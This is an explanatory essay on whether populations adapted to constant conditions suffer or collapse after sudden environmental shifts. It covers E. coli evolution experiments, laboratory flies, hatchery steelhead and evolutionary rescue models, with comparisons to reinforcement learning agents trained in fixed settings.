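# Do populations of agents selected in stable environments collapse under sudden shifts?

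## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A population that adapts to constant conditions for many generations may lose some of its ability to live under other conditions, and a sudden change can then harm or destroy it. Evolutionary biologists have looked for this effect in viruses, bacteria, algae and insects. Machine-learning researchers face a version of it whenever they train a program in one setting and use it in another.

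In *Experimental test of the contributions of initial variation and new mutations*, Izutsu and Lenski (2022) took six lineages of *Escherichia coli* that had lived on glucose for 50,000 generations in a long-running evolution experiment and moved them to D-serine, an amino acid. Every day they transferred one hundredth of each culture to a fresh tube, so a population had to grow a hundredfold a day, between six and seven doublings, to maintain its size. All 72 populations in the study survived the full 300 days, or about 2,000 generations. Their fitness on D-serine rose quickly at first and more slowly later.

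This experiment does not show that a long stable history is harmless. Izutsu and Lenski chose D-serine partly because they knew these lineages could already grow on it fast enough to withstand the daily dilution. If the bacteria had been unable to use the new food at all, five transfers would have reduced a culture of 500 million cells to less than one cell.

A *stable environment* means conditions of selection or training that stay the same over the whole period considered. A *shock* is a lasting change in those conditions that happens quickly compared with the population's rate of adaptation. Examples are the swap from glucose to D-serine and the transfer of a driving program from American roads to British ones. *Selection history* is the sequence of environments that a population went through before the test. *Collapse* means extinction for organisms, but trained agents cannot die, so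 for them it can only mean the loss of most of their performance.

### Fitness, specialists and generalists

Selection occurs when heritable differences between individuals affect how many descendants they leave. *Fitness* is the measure of this reproductive success. In bacteria, researchers can calculate it by letting an evolved strain compete with a reference strain for a day, then dividing the evolved strain's growth rate by the reference strain's. *Experimental evolution with E. coli in diverse resource environments* (Cooper and Lenski, 2010) reports an average fitness of 1.21 for six populations that had spent 2,000 generations on glucose, meaning a growth rate 21% above the ancestor's.

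That number applies only to glucose. On lactose, another sugar, all six populations had become less fit than their ancestor. Six other populations that evolved on lactose reached a fitness of about 1.43 on that sugar, with no significant loss on glucose. So even in one species with two sugars, whether adapting to one sugar reduced fitness on the other depended on which sugar the population had evolved on.

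A *specialist* does well in a narrow range of conditions, while a *generalist* does acceptably in a wide one. Plant-eating pests are a standard example. According to *Effective specialist or jack of all trades?*, a specialist finds its host plant quickly and overcomes the plant's defences but has few hosts to turn to, while a generalist is less likely to be left without a host but may exploit each one less efficiently. *Is dietary or microhabitat specialization associated with environmental heterogeneity in horned lizards* sets out the received view that constant environments yield specialists and variable ones yield generalists.

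Vaughn Cooper's *The Origins of Specialization* (2014) describes biologists' two main explanations for why specialists become less fit in other environments. In *antagonistic pleiotropy*, a mutation that helps in the current environment is harmful in another. In *mutation accumulation*, mutations that have no effect in the current environment but are harmful in others build up because selection doesn't remove them.

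Not every response to new conditions needs a genetic change. A bird that breeds earlier in a warm spring and later in a cold one does so with the same genes. *Phenotypic plasticity* is this ability of one genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word plasticity, for a neural network's remaining ability to learn something new. That is a separate idea, called learning plasticity here.)

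Other responses do need heritable differences, and it matters whether these already exist when the shock arrives. Those that do are called *standing variation*. Izutsu and Lenski varied it by starting some populations from a single clone, with essentially no variation, and others from mixtures of up to six whole populations. In the mixtures, the founders best suited to D-serine spread within about 50 generations. But by generation 500, average fitness no longer differed between the treatments, because new mutations had made up the difference.

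The same experiment gives an example of *evolvability*, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful heritable variation. Fitness at the time of the shock was a poor predictor of fitness 2,000 generations later. In all 18 mixtures of clones, and in 15 of the 18 mixtures of whole populations, the majority at the end descended from founders other than those that spread first. Two of the lineages that overtook the early leaders had previously evolved unusually high mutation rates, which may be why they improved more. Izutsu and Lenski also allow that new mutations may have worked better on some genetic backgrounds than on others.

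Evolvability also depends on what a lineage has acquired from its past. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, compares a nervous system that recognises the exact outline of a rattlesnake with one that recognises what snakes have in common. Both work while rattlesnakes are the only danger, but only the second also recognises a new kind of snake.

### One question or three

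The question of whether such populations collapse combines three things that an experimenter would measure separately: how far performance falls at the shock, whether the population survives, and how fast it recovers.

The fall is a property of the types present at the moment of change, before any further selection. Survival depends on the fall and on how much growth the population could lose and still replace itself. Bacteria that can grow a thousandfold between dilutions but need only a hundredfold will withstand a large drop in growth, whereas a population that was barely replacing itself can die out after a small one. A shrinking population may still recover if better-adapted types spread before it disappears, which biologists call *evolutionary rescue*. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010) point out in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* that populations with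 a low maximum growth rate go extinct before they can adapt to rapid change.

Populations that differ widely in fitness just after a shift can become similar as they adapt. Gerstein (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, recounts a 1995 experiment by Travisano and colleagues with twelve lines of *E. coli* that had spent 2,000 generations on glucose. The lines were about equally fit on glucose but differed widely on maltose, a sugar they had not been living on. The researchers founded three new populations from each line and kept all 36 on maltose for 1,000 generations, after which their fitness there was similar. The serious problem that some lines had on the first day would therefore have been hard to detect at the end.

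### A worked example with two tolerance curves

A *tolerance curve* shows fitness as a function of some condition such as temperature. The simplest form is a symmetric bell, which *A Unimodal Species Response Model Relating Traits to Environment* describes with three quantities: the optimum, the width and the maximum. If *d* is the distance from the optimum, *s* the width and *h* the height of the peak, then fitness is

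w(d) = h · exp(−d² / 2s²)

The area under the curve is proportional to its height times its width, h × s. If that area is fixed, a wider curve must be lower, which captures the proverb that a jack of all trades is master of none. For example, a specialist might have a width of 2 °C and a peak of 1, and a generalist a width of 4 °C and a peak of 0.5, both with their optimum at the old temperature.

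| Shift in temperature | Fitness of the narrow curve | Fitness of the wide curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 °C | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 2.7 °C | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 °C | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 6 °C | 0.01 | 0.16 |

At the old optimum the specialist is twice as fit. Setting the two formulas equal gives the shift at which the advantage changes sides:

d² = 2 · ln(s₂/s₁) · s₁²s₂² / (s₂² − s₁²)

With s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 4, *d*² is about 7.4 and *d* is about 2.7 °C. This crossing point depends only weakly on the generalist's width. It is just above 2 °C if the generalist is only slightly wider than the specialist, and about 3.4 °C if the generalist is four times as wide, with a peak of 0.25. Under the equal-area assumption, the generalist can do better than the specialist only if the shift exceeds the specialist's width.

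In the 2 °C row, the specialist has lost 39% of its fitness and the generalist only 12%, but the specialist is still the fitter of the two. The specialist would therefore appear fragile in a study that reports losses relative to each population's own starting point, but superior in one that compares the populations' fitness directly. Both findings would be correct, because they measure different things.

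Suppose a population shrinks whenever its fitness is below a threshold of 0.2. The specialist's fitness falls below this threshold at a shift of about 3.6 °C, and the generalist's at about 5.4 °C. Both populations persist after smaller shifts, and both decline and need evolutionary rescue after larger ones. For shifts between these two values, the generalist persists and the specialist declines because its curve is narrower.

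There is a plausible mechanism for the equal-area assumption. Chevin and colleagues show that if phenotypic plasticity widens the curve, and the machinery for plasticity reduces fitness even when it is not in use, then a wider curve will have a lower peak. *Generalist–specialist trade-off during thermal acclimation* gives another reason: biochemical processes can run at their maximum only under one set of conditions.

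Chevin and colleagues call the evidence for a trade-off between the width and height of a curve controversial, and *The Potential for Physiological Performance Curves to Shape Environmental Effects* calls it limited. *Field-based insights to the evolution of specialization* studied two plant species, a generalist and a specialist. In both, genotypes that did well at one level of light and crowding tended to do well at others, with no sign of the expected trade-off, though a limited genetic sample could have hidden one. Without a trade-off, a wide curve can be as high as a narrow one, and the specialist has no advantage to lose. Real temperature curves are also lopsided. Fitness drops steeply near the upper limit, so a few degrees of warming can reduce fitness much more than the same amount of cooling.

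### How agents learn

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives some information about its surroundings, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. An agent in a maze might get 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. The rule that turns information into actions is the agent's *policy*, usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers called weights. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that the typical aim is the policy with the highest expected (average) reward, and that the usual mathematics assumes the environment will be the same after training as during it. A situation that never comes up in training doesn't affect that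 average, so nothing in the training objective favors a policy that would handle it well.

*Population-based training* is closer to breeding. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network learns, such as how much each update changes the weights. Many networks train side by side with different settings, and from time to time an altered copy of a strong one replaces a weak one. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) uses the word "fitness" for a network's score. The copy receives the weights along with the settings, so it inherits what its parent learned. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian.

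In *self-play*, an agent practises against, or together with, copies of itself. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, learned this way. Self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage without any human games. It also makes the other player a part of the environment that varies little. Two copies that have to pass through the same doorway can settle on "whoever is on the left goes first" and never collide, but then fail with an agent that learned the opposite rule. Researchers test for this with *cross-play*, which pairs agents that trained separately. For an agent that has only met its own copies, a new partner can be a sudden change in environment even though the rules of the game are the same.

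### Where organisms and agents part ways

There is a reasonable basis for comparing biological evolution with the training of artificial agents. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variants differ in survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. These conditions don't require DNA. Population-based training meets all three, since the networks differ, the algorithm chooses which to copy by their scores, and the copies resemble the originals. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single agent fits less well because it has no population and the algorithm works out which changes should raise the reward, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. Even so, like natural selection, it improves performance only in the conditions it encounters.

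Bacteria and AI agents differ most in how they can recover. Bacteria on D-serine go on evolving, but developers usually stop changing an agent's weights before they deploy it. *SoftModel* (2026) describes this as normal practice, and Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, note that most studies assume a stationary environment and a model that stays fixed once deployed. Such an agent cannot recover through further selection. It recovers only if its developers notice the problem and retrain it.

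Some agents do keep learning after deployment. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys methods that write information back into a system while it is in use, some of which update the weights, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) covers agents that learn from feedback in deployment although their weights stay frozen. A frozen agent may also respond differently to different inputs, much as the bird with its fixed genes breeds earlier in a warm year. This is closer to phenotypic plasticity than to evolution, and the agent's training limits how far it can adjust.

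Agents also don't become fewer when they perform badly. A failing population of bacteria has fewer cells each day, and so fewer chances of a helpful mutation, which makes its failure harder to reverse. Population-based training keeps the number of networks constant however poor their scores. The question of survival therefore has no direct counterpart for agents, and whether a frozen agent recovers depends mostly on its developers. The remaining question is about the drop in performance after a shift. A biological result about extinction risk applies to trained agents only with some argument that the drop in fitness, rather than the shrinking population, caused the damage.

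Designers also choose the agents' environments. Boudry and Friederich regard direction by intelligent designers as the most important difference between AI development and Darwinian evolution, and they liken it to domestication. Unlike evolution, which has no foresight, a designer can hold conditions constant or vary them according to a plan, called a *curriculum*, to prepare an agent for changes that have not happened yet.

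Even so, Lehman and colleagues think that evolution copes better with the unforeseen, citing the zebra mussel. It reached the North American Great Lakes from Europe in the late 1980s, in the ballast tanks of ships, and spread rapidly though the waters were new to it. Its spread is evidence against the idea that adaptation to one place always leaves a species helpless in another. It is weaker evidence about stable environments, because invasive species are by definition the arrivals that succeeded, and because no European river stays constant for thousands of generations. Conditions are much more constant for bacteria in a laboratory, and for an agent whose designers never change its training environment.

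## How abilities that go unused are lost

The lineages that Izutsu and Lenski moved to D-serine came from an experiment that Lenski started in 1988, in conditions about as stable as biologists can make them. Twelve populations of *E. coli*, all descended from one strain, live in small flasks at 37 °C and feed on glucose. They inherited the machinery for using dozens of other foods but have had little occasion to use it for tens of thousands of generations. Researchers freeze samples along the way, so they can compare a population with its ancestors and see which abilities it has lost, and when.

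### Two ways to lose an ability

The timing matters because we can rarely tell the cause from the end result. Many cave animals are blind, and *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (Cooper, 2000) gives two ways selection could have removed their eyes. Eyes may be a liability in the dark because they can be injured or infected, or selection may have favored other organs at the expense of the eyes. Both would be antagonistic pleiotropy. But blindness could equally come from mutation accumulation, since mutations that damage the eyes no longer matter to an animal that lives in the dark.

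These explanations lead to different expectations in an experiment with a frozen record. If each loss is a side effect of an improvement, losses should occur when improvements do. In Lenski's populations, losses should therefore come early, because fitness on glucose rose about ten times as fast in the first 5,000 generations as between generations 15,000 and 20,000. The same abilities should also disappear in most of the populations, because large populations under identical conditions tend to acquire the same few very useful mutations.

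The ability to use the sugar ribose disappeared in this way. All 12 populations lost it within 2,000 generations, through deletions in the genes for it, and Cooper found that mutants with only this change did slightly better on glucose. The deletions also happen unusually often, so every population had many chances to acquire one.

Mutation accumulation should be slower and steadier. Suppose that each cell acquires on average *u* new neutral mutations per generation and that there are *N* cells. The population then produces *N·u* neutral mutations per generation. None of them has an advantage, so each has a chance of 1/*N* of eventually spreading to the whole population, and the rate at which neutral mutations take over is

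N·u × 1/N = u

The population size cancels out, leaving only the mutation rate. Cooper estimated this rate at 0.0025 mutations per genome per generation, or about 25 in 10,000 generations. Cooper's tests of food use could detect changes in perhaps 5 to 20% of the genome, and only about a third of mutations there would have a visible effect. By this estimate, an ordinary population should have acquired about one detectable mutation in 10,000 generations, and chance would determine which food it affected.

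Three of the twelve populations became *mutators* within the first 8,500 generations. They had a defect in DNA repair, which can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold. Cooper estimated that these three should have had about 76, 70 and 15 detectable mutations by generation 10,000. Losses that came late and mostly in mutators would therefore be evidence of mutation accumulation, while early losses across all the populations would be evidence of trade-offs.

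These bacteria don't exchange genes, so a mutation that damages an unused ability can spread simply because it arose in the same cell as a very useful mutation. This *hitchhiking* would produce early losses without any trade-off, but it is a poor explanation for the loss of the same ability in population after population.

### The case for trade-offs at 20,000 generations

Vaughn Cooper and Lenski tested these expectations in 2000. They took three clones from each population at generations 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 and placed them in commercial test plates. Each well holds a different food and a dye that changes color as the cells break the food down for energy. Of the 95 foods, 64 gave useful information.

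After 2,000 generations, the populations as a group had become worse at using nine of the foods. The number rose to 16 after 10,000 generations and was still 16 after 20,000. The mutators, whose mutation rate was a hundredfold higher, could use a slightly narrower range of foods than the other populations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.199). Cooper and Lenski concluded that trade-offs were the main cause of the losses, because they happened early, were shared across populations, and the higher mutation rate made little difference to them.

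Cooper found the lack of a mutator effect surprising and offered two possible reasons. Mutations that damage an unused ability may often also be somewhat harmful on glucose, in which case selection would remove them. The plates may also have missed mutations with small effects.

### Measuring growth instead of respiration

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the plate test on samples of the same populations from generations 20,000 and 50,000. They saw much the same declines as before, but respiration also fell on glucose. That fall could not reflect a loss of ability, because the populations had become about 70% fitter on glucose by generation 20,000. One population had also evolved the ability to live on citrate, an ingredient of the medium that the ancestor could not use as food. Yet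 on the plates, its response to citrate was indistinguishable from that of strains that still couldn't use it.

Leiby and Marx therefore measured how fast the bacteria grew on each food in shaken wells, which were more like the flasks than the still plates were. Growth and respiration were only weakly related. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the cells respired but did not grow. Even after Leiby and Marx excluded the cases where only one occurred, respiration accounted for just 18% of the variation in growth rate.

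The table compares each strain with the ancestor on each food and counts each comparison as one case. Leiby and Marx give the totals and part of the breakdown, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| Strains | Grew faster | Grew more slowly or not at all | Share that declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 20,000, all | 165 | 99 | 38% |
| Generation 20,000, non-mutators | 118 | 58 | 33% |
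| Generation 20,000, mutators | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| Generation 50,000, all | 119 | 167 | 58% |
| Generation 50,000, non-mutators | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| Generation 50,000, mutators | 39 | 115 | 75% |

At generation 20,000, when Cooper and Lenski had seen widespread loss, gains outnumbered losses by five to three. Most of the foods tested were ones on which the earlier study had reported declines, so the choice of foods should, if anything, have favored finding losses. By generation 50,000 losses outnumbered gains, but only because of the mutators. After more than two decades on glucose, populations with a normal mutation rate still had more gains than losses.

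The change of method explains why the results at generation 20,000 differ so much. The evolved strains had apparently become worse at changing the dye's color under the plate conditions, whatever the food. Averaged across foods, 11.3 of the 12 strains showed reduced respiration, but only 5.3 grew more slowly. Such a general decline looks just like the parallel losses that Cooper and Lenski had interpreted as evidence of trade-offs. It appeared in both mutators and non-mutators, so it probably also obscured any difference between them.

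But a better test alone would not have revealed the mutators' losses in 2000, because even by growth rate, the mutators were only slightly worse off than the rest at generation 20,000 (p = 0.03). By generation 50,000, five of the seven mutator strains had declined on nearly every alternative food. One of the two exceptions had become a mutator late. The other shares its flask with a second type of *E. coli* and feeds on the remains of that type's dead cells as well as glucose.

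Cooper accepted the new result in 2014, attributed the mutators' losses to a lack of selection, and expected the same decay to take much longer in the other populations.

### How the damage happens, and why there is so little of it

Leiby and Marx also tested whether mutations had damaged the enzymes for unused foods. Random changes to a protein tend to make it less stable, and an unstable protein works better in cooler conditions. If the enzymes were damaged, lowering the temperature from 37 °C to 30 °C should help the mutators in particular. Relative to the ancestor, mutators from generation 50,000 grew better at 30 °C than at 37 °C in 98 cases and worse in 37 cases, although they had spent their entire history at 37 °C. Non-mutators grew better in 56 cases and worse in 57. In 61 cases a mutator had stopped growing on a food, and in 35 of these it grew again at 30 °C. An ability that seems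 to have disappeared may therefore survive in a damaged form. The repair defect alone cannot explain the sensitivity to temperature, because the mutators from generation 20,000 were not sensitive in this way.

None of this rules out trade-offs. Different populations may have adapted through different mutations with different side effects, in which case they would not all lose the same abilities. Leiby and Marx acknowledge that only experiments on individual mutations could settle how many losses are side effects of adaptation. The loss of growth on ribose is one clear case, and growth on maltose also declined in many of the populations.

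The best evidence for a trade-off in these flasks concerns temperature. Cooper reports in the dissertation that the populations came to grow faster at moderate temperatures and more slowly at very high and very low ones, so their tolerance curve became taller and narrower. Most of the change happened in the first 2,000 generations. Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001), in *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations*, found that mutators declined no more at the extremes than other populations did. They measured growth, so the trouble with the dye doesn't affect this result. Over the same 20,000 generations, then, the bacteria became more specialized in temperature, while many of them became better at using other foods.

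Bacteria may get better at using foods they never receive because some mutations help with laboratory life in general, for instance by switching off burdensome genes, and so help on any food. Another possible reason is that the flask contains more than glucose. The cells excrete acetate as they grow, about twice as much by generation 50,000 as at the start, and they run out of glucose within a few hours of each transfer. Acetate is then available to any cell that can use it, and by generation 20,000 growth had improved most consistently on acetate. Strains from four populations also began to grow within two days on succinate and related compounds, while the ancestor seems to need more than four days. These compounds may also leak from living or dead cells.

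The need to build a whole cell out of glucose also protects many genes. The bacteria have to make all their own components, and some of the reactions that break down other foods share intermediates with the reactions that build those components. Cooper recalls a colleague's confident prediction that the populations would have lost everything they didn't use, but genes that look unused may still be in use.

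It is still hard to predict which abilities a population will lose. Leiby and Marx used a computer model of the bacterium's metabolism and found no relationship between how similarly cells process a food to glucose and whether they keep the ability to use it. Maddamsetti (2022), in *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, followed the populations' DNA over 62,750 generations and found that selection had preserved different enzymes in different populations.

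A constant environment can also create a new weakness without taking away an old ability. The medium has always contained citrate, which binds iron. According to *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, several populations now need citrate to grow at their best on glucose, the food to which they are best adapted. Leiby and Marx left citrate out of their main tests, but when they added it back, mutators still showed significantly more declines than non-mutators.

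Unused abilities are not always lost this slowly. Lenski's populations never fall below about five million cells, which is large enough for selection to remove all but the mildest harmful mutations. In a small population, mutations that do more harm can spread to every member by chance. The dissertation describes an experiment in which Funchain and colleagues repeatedly reduced mutator strains of *E. coli* to very small numbers. The bacteria lost fitness outright, and they lost the ability to use foods across a scattering of different pathways.

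In *The problem of mediocre generalists*, a review of why specialists persist, Visher and Boots (2020) caution that laboratory tests that find no trade-off may miss the costs, because researchers often run them under simple conditions with plenty of food.

### Flies in the laboratory

Animals can lose abilities much faster than these bacteria did. Over three years in laboratory culture, fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*) rapidly lost resistance to starvation and to drying out. Harmful mutations could hardly have accumulated quickly enough to cause this. More likely, selection favored another trait, such as early fertility, that tends to go with poor resistance. Laboratories often breed only from eggs that young adults lay. Because the flies never face drought there, one that puts its resources into early eggs will leave more descendants than one that could survive a drought.

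In *Rates and Patterns of Laboratory Adaptation in (Mostly) Insects*, Hoffmann and Ross (2018) reviewed studies across invertebrates and found that laboratory lines tend to be more sensitive to stress. They think the likely reason is that selection for resistance has relaxed. The median rate of change across traits was 0.033 haldanes, or 0.033 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, a trait would change by one standard deviation in about 30 generations, though the estimates were lower in studies that covered more generations.

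Heat resistance has not declined in the same way. *Parallel trait adaptation across opposing thermal environments in experimental Drosophila melanogaster populations* (Tobler, Hermisson and Schlötterer, 2015) cites two studies, on different *Drosophila* species, in which resistance to heat shock did not change over several generations of laboratory culture. In one of them, the flies also came to recover faster from cold. *Changes in Thermotolerance and Hsp70 Expression with Domestication in Drosophila Melanogaster* (Krebs, 2001) found no correlation between heat tolerance and time in the laboratory, and suggested that culture may have little effect on heat tolerance as long as populations are large.

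In *Environmental heterogeneity does not affect levels of phenotypic plasticity in natural populations*, Manenti, Sørensen and Loeschcke (2017) compared flies from a laboratory population, kept at constant temperature for about 100 generations, with flies newly caught at the Danish site where that population originated. The laboratory flies stayed on their feet longer in a tube at 37.5 °C. Manenti and colleagues also raised both groups under steady and fluctuating temperatures to measure their phenotypic plasticity, or how far their traits adjusted. The laboratory flies were as plastic as the wild ones in every trait except development time. This is only one laboratory population, and it may have differed from the newly caught flies from the beginning. Even so, its flies could still withstand heat and adjust to temperature after about 100 generations in constant conditions.

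Differences between species seem to survive captivity too. In a ScienceNordic article about their 2018 study, Maclean and colleagues report that time in the laboratory may weaken the relationships between traits that they see in field-caught flies but doesn't remove them.

Captive animals can decline for reasons other than constant conditions. In *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations*, Woodworth, Montgomery and colleagues list inbreeding, loss of genetic diversity and new harmful mutations alongside adaptation to captivity. The first three can harm a small population in any environment. When captive animals do badly in the wild, researchers therefore have to separate these causes before attributing the result to constant conditions.

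### Hatchery fish in the river

Steelhead are rainbow trout that migrate to the sea and return to rivers to spawn. Hatcheries protect the young from many of the dangers of a river and then release them. Biologists can then compare how well these fish reproduce with how well wild fish reproduce in the same water. The usual measure is the number of offspring per hatchery fish divided by the number per wild fish, so 1 means they reproduce equally well.

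Much of the evidence comes from the Hood River in Oregon. *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild* reviews the results for hatchery steelhead whose parents were both wild. Across the spawning years 1995 to 2000, these fish averaged 0.74 times as many offspring as wild fish. The yearly figures ranged from 0.37 to 1.05 for males and from 0.50 to 1.26 for females. Araki and colleagues had first analyzed only the years 1995 to 1997 and, after correcting for fishing, found nearly equal success. According to the review, that correction is doubtful because it assumed that anglers had caught only hatchery fish. Even without it, the averages for those three years were 0.865 for males and 0.984 for females, so the later years lowered the overall average.

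Hatchery steelhead reproduce much less successfully in the wild when their parents were also hatchery fish. *Broodstock History Strongly Influences Natural Spawning Success in Hatchery Steelhead (Oncorhynchus mykiss)* (Ford, Murdoch and colleagues, 2016) used genetic tests to match 5,497 young fish to 6,200 possible parents in the Wenatchee River in Washington State. Hatchery fish with two hatchery parents had less than 20% of the reproductive success of wild fish. Hatchery females with two wild parents did at least as well as wild females, while such males ranged from 26 to 93% of the wild level. All of these hatchery fish grew up in a hatchery, so their own upbringing cannot explain the gap between them. Their parents' history must matter, most obviously through the genes they passed on, though a hatchery mother might also affect her young in other ways.

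One way to isolate the inherited part of the handicap is to study river-hatched fish with hatchery ancestors. On the Hood River, Araki and colleagues found that such fish reproduced less successfully than wild-born fish with no recent hatchery ancestry. But Kitada and colleagues later re-analyzed the data to allow for variance and bias in the estimates and could not rule out equal success, according to *A single generation in the wild increases fitness for descendants of hatchery‐origin*. In Chinook salmon on another Oregon river, the McKenzie, wild-born descendants of hatchery fish produced more young than hatchery fish did, and about as many as other wild-born salmon. Either most of the handicap came from the hatchery upbringing and was never inherited, or a single generation of selection in the river removed much of it.

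A quick recovery like this is possible if the variants that suit a river have only become rarer in the hatchery, because selection can make them common again. But the bacteria that lost their ribose genes would need to evolve a new way to use ribose, because no single mutation can restore a stretch of DNA that is gone from the whole population.

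## After a sudden change: extinction or recovery

A population shrinks when its fitness, here meaning the average number of surviving offspring per individual, is below 1. Yearly restocking can keep hatchery fish in a river even if they reproduce poorly there, but most populations get no such help. If a shock lowers their fitness below 1, their survival depends on evolutionary rescue, the spread of a better-adapted type before the last individual dies. Gomulkiewicz and Holt introduced the term in 1995, and *Modeling evolutionary rescue*, by Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, reviews the theory and experiments that followed.

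### A race with a U-shaped curve

The simplest model has only two types. Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, start with *N* individuals, nearly all of the old type. After the shock, the old type shrinks by a fraction *r* every generation. A rare rescuing type, which differs by a single mutation, grows by a fraction *g* instead. (Orr and Unckless write *g* as *s* − *r*, where *s* is the rescuing type's advantage over the old type.)

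The total falls at first because almost everyone belongs to the old type, and it rises once the rescuing type has become numerous. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, worked out this U-shaped curve for the populations that survive. If a few copies of the rescuing type exist when the shock arrives, the average size after *t* generations is approximately

N · e^(−rt) + e^(gt) / 2g

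The table applies this formula to a population of 10,000 in which the old type shrinks by 10% per generation and the rescuing type grows by 5%.

| Generations after the shock | Old type | Rescuing type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | a few | 10,000 |
| 25 | 821 | 35 | 856 |
| 51 | 61 | 128 | 189 |
| 75 | 6 | 425 | 431 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,484 | 1,484 |
| 138 | 0 | 9,923 | 9,923 |

The rescuing type is ten times as common as it would be if it had grown steadily from one individual. Most lineages that start from one individual die out by chance within a few generations. The ones that survive tend to be those that happened to multiply quickly at the start.

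The population reaches its lowest point after ln(2rN)/(r + g) generations, about 51 here. If it has to wait for a new mutation, the low point comes slightly later and is deeper, at about 145 individuals. Even a population that recovers can therefore lose more than 98% of its members first. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, point out that a population this small may go extinct from causes unrelated to the new conditions, such as inbreeding or a run of bad luck.

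### The chance of winning the race

A single copy of the rescuing type usually dies out, because its carrier may leave no offspring even though the type grows on average. When *g* is small, the chance that one copy founds a lasting lineage is about 2*g*. With *g* = 0.05, about nine in ten copies die out.

Some copies arise by mutation after the shock. If *u* is the mutation rate per individual, *N·u* copies arise in the first generation, *N·u*(1 − *r*) in the second, and so on as the population shrinks. The total is *N·u/r*.

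Other copies of the rescuing type already exist when the environment changes. If selection in the old environment removed a fraction *d* of these copies every generation while mutation added *N·u* new ones, gains and losses balanced at *N·u/d* copies.

Multiplying both numbers by 2*g* gives the expected number of successful rescuers. If each copy succeeds or fails independently, the chance that none succeeds is *e* to the minus that number, and so

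P(rescue) = 1 − exp[ −(2g·N·u/r + 2g·N·u/d) ]

The next table uses *N·u* = 0.1, or one new copy every ten generations in the full-sized population. As before, *r* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.05. Only the old cost differs between the columns.

| | Old cost d = 0.01 | Old cost d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average copies present at the shock | 10 | 0.2 |
| Average copies from later mutation | 1 | 1 |
| Expected successful rescuers | 1.1 | 0.12 |
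| Chance of rescue, simple formula | 67% | 11% |
| Chance of rescue, allowing for luck in the starting number | 37% | 11% |

The last row corrects an error in the simple formula, which treats every population as if it had the average number of copies. When the mutation was only slightly harmful before the change, the average is ten copies, but about half of populations have none and some have dozens. The surplus copies in some populations don't help those with none. Orr and Unckless therefore replace the factor exp(−2*g·N·u/d*) with (1 + *g/d*) raised to the power −2*N·u*. Their computer simulations agree well with the corrected version, so 37% is the better estimate. When *d*, the mutation's harm before the change, is much larger than *g*, the two versions give nearly the same answer.

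### What the old environment leaves behind

The two populations in the table have the same size and mutation rate and suffer the same shock, but one is more than three times as likely to survive because the rescuing type reduced fitness less in the old environment. New mutations alone would give each a 9.5% chance of survival. The rest of each population's chance comes from variants already present before the shock, and the old environment determined how common those were.

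While conditions stay constant, selection keeps removing types that are harmful in them, including any that would be useful later. But a longer stable period soon makes no further difference. Uecker and colleagues show that the gap between the stock and its balance is multiplied by (1 − *d*) every generation, where *d* is the type's fitness disadvantage. If *d* is 1%, nearly all of the gap closes within a few hundred generations, so in this model the stock is no smaller after 50,000 stable generations than after 1,000. If *d* is 50%, the stock reaches its balance within about ten generations.

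Rescuing mutants may also have had little or no disadvantage before the change. Uecker and colleagues cite experiments in which some had no measurable disadvantage, and others in which mutants that survived harsh changes had no greater disadvantage than those that survived mild ones. A type with no disadvantage can become much more common by chance. In an example from Orr and Unckless, a population of 10,000 has a mutation rate of one in a million and declines by 1% per generation, while the rescuing type grows by 2%. New mutations save the population in 3.9% of cases. Existing copies save it in 2.2% of cases if the type had a 1% disadvantage before the change, but in 10.5% if it was neutral. The mutations that accumulate unseen in a stable environment can therefore help as well as harm. Orr and Unckless consider it a key open question how often a mutation with no effect in one environment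 has a large benefit in another.

A larger shock makes rescue less likely because the population produces fewer mutants before it disappears and each mutant grows more slowly. If the decline in that example is 2% instead of 1%, both quantities halve, and the chance of rescue by new mutation drops from 3.9% to 1.0%. Rescue also has little time to occur. In the worked example with a 10% decline, half of all successful new mutations arise within the first seven generations, while the population is still large.

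These results depend on one mutation being enough. Wahl and Campos (2023) found in *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes* that rescue is less likely when only a limited set of mutations is available, as with many kinds of drug resistance. If none of those mutations can save the population, their recurrence doesn't help. Where many genes each contribute a little, more genetic variation lets a population adapt faster. But according to Chevin and Bridle, it also lowers average fitness, because more individuals are far from the current optimum.

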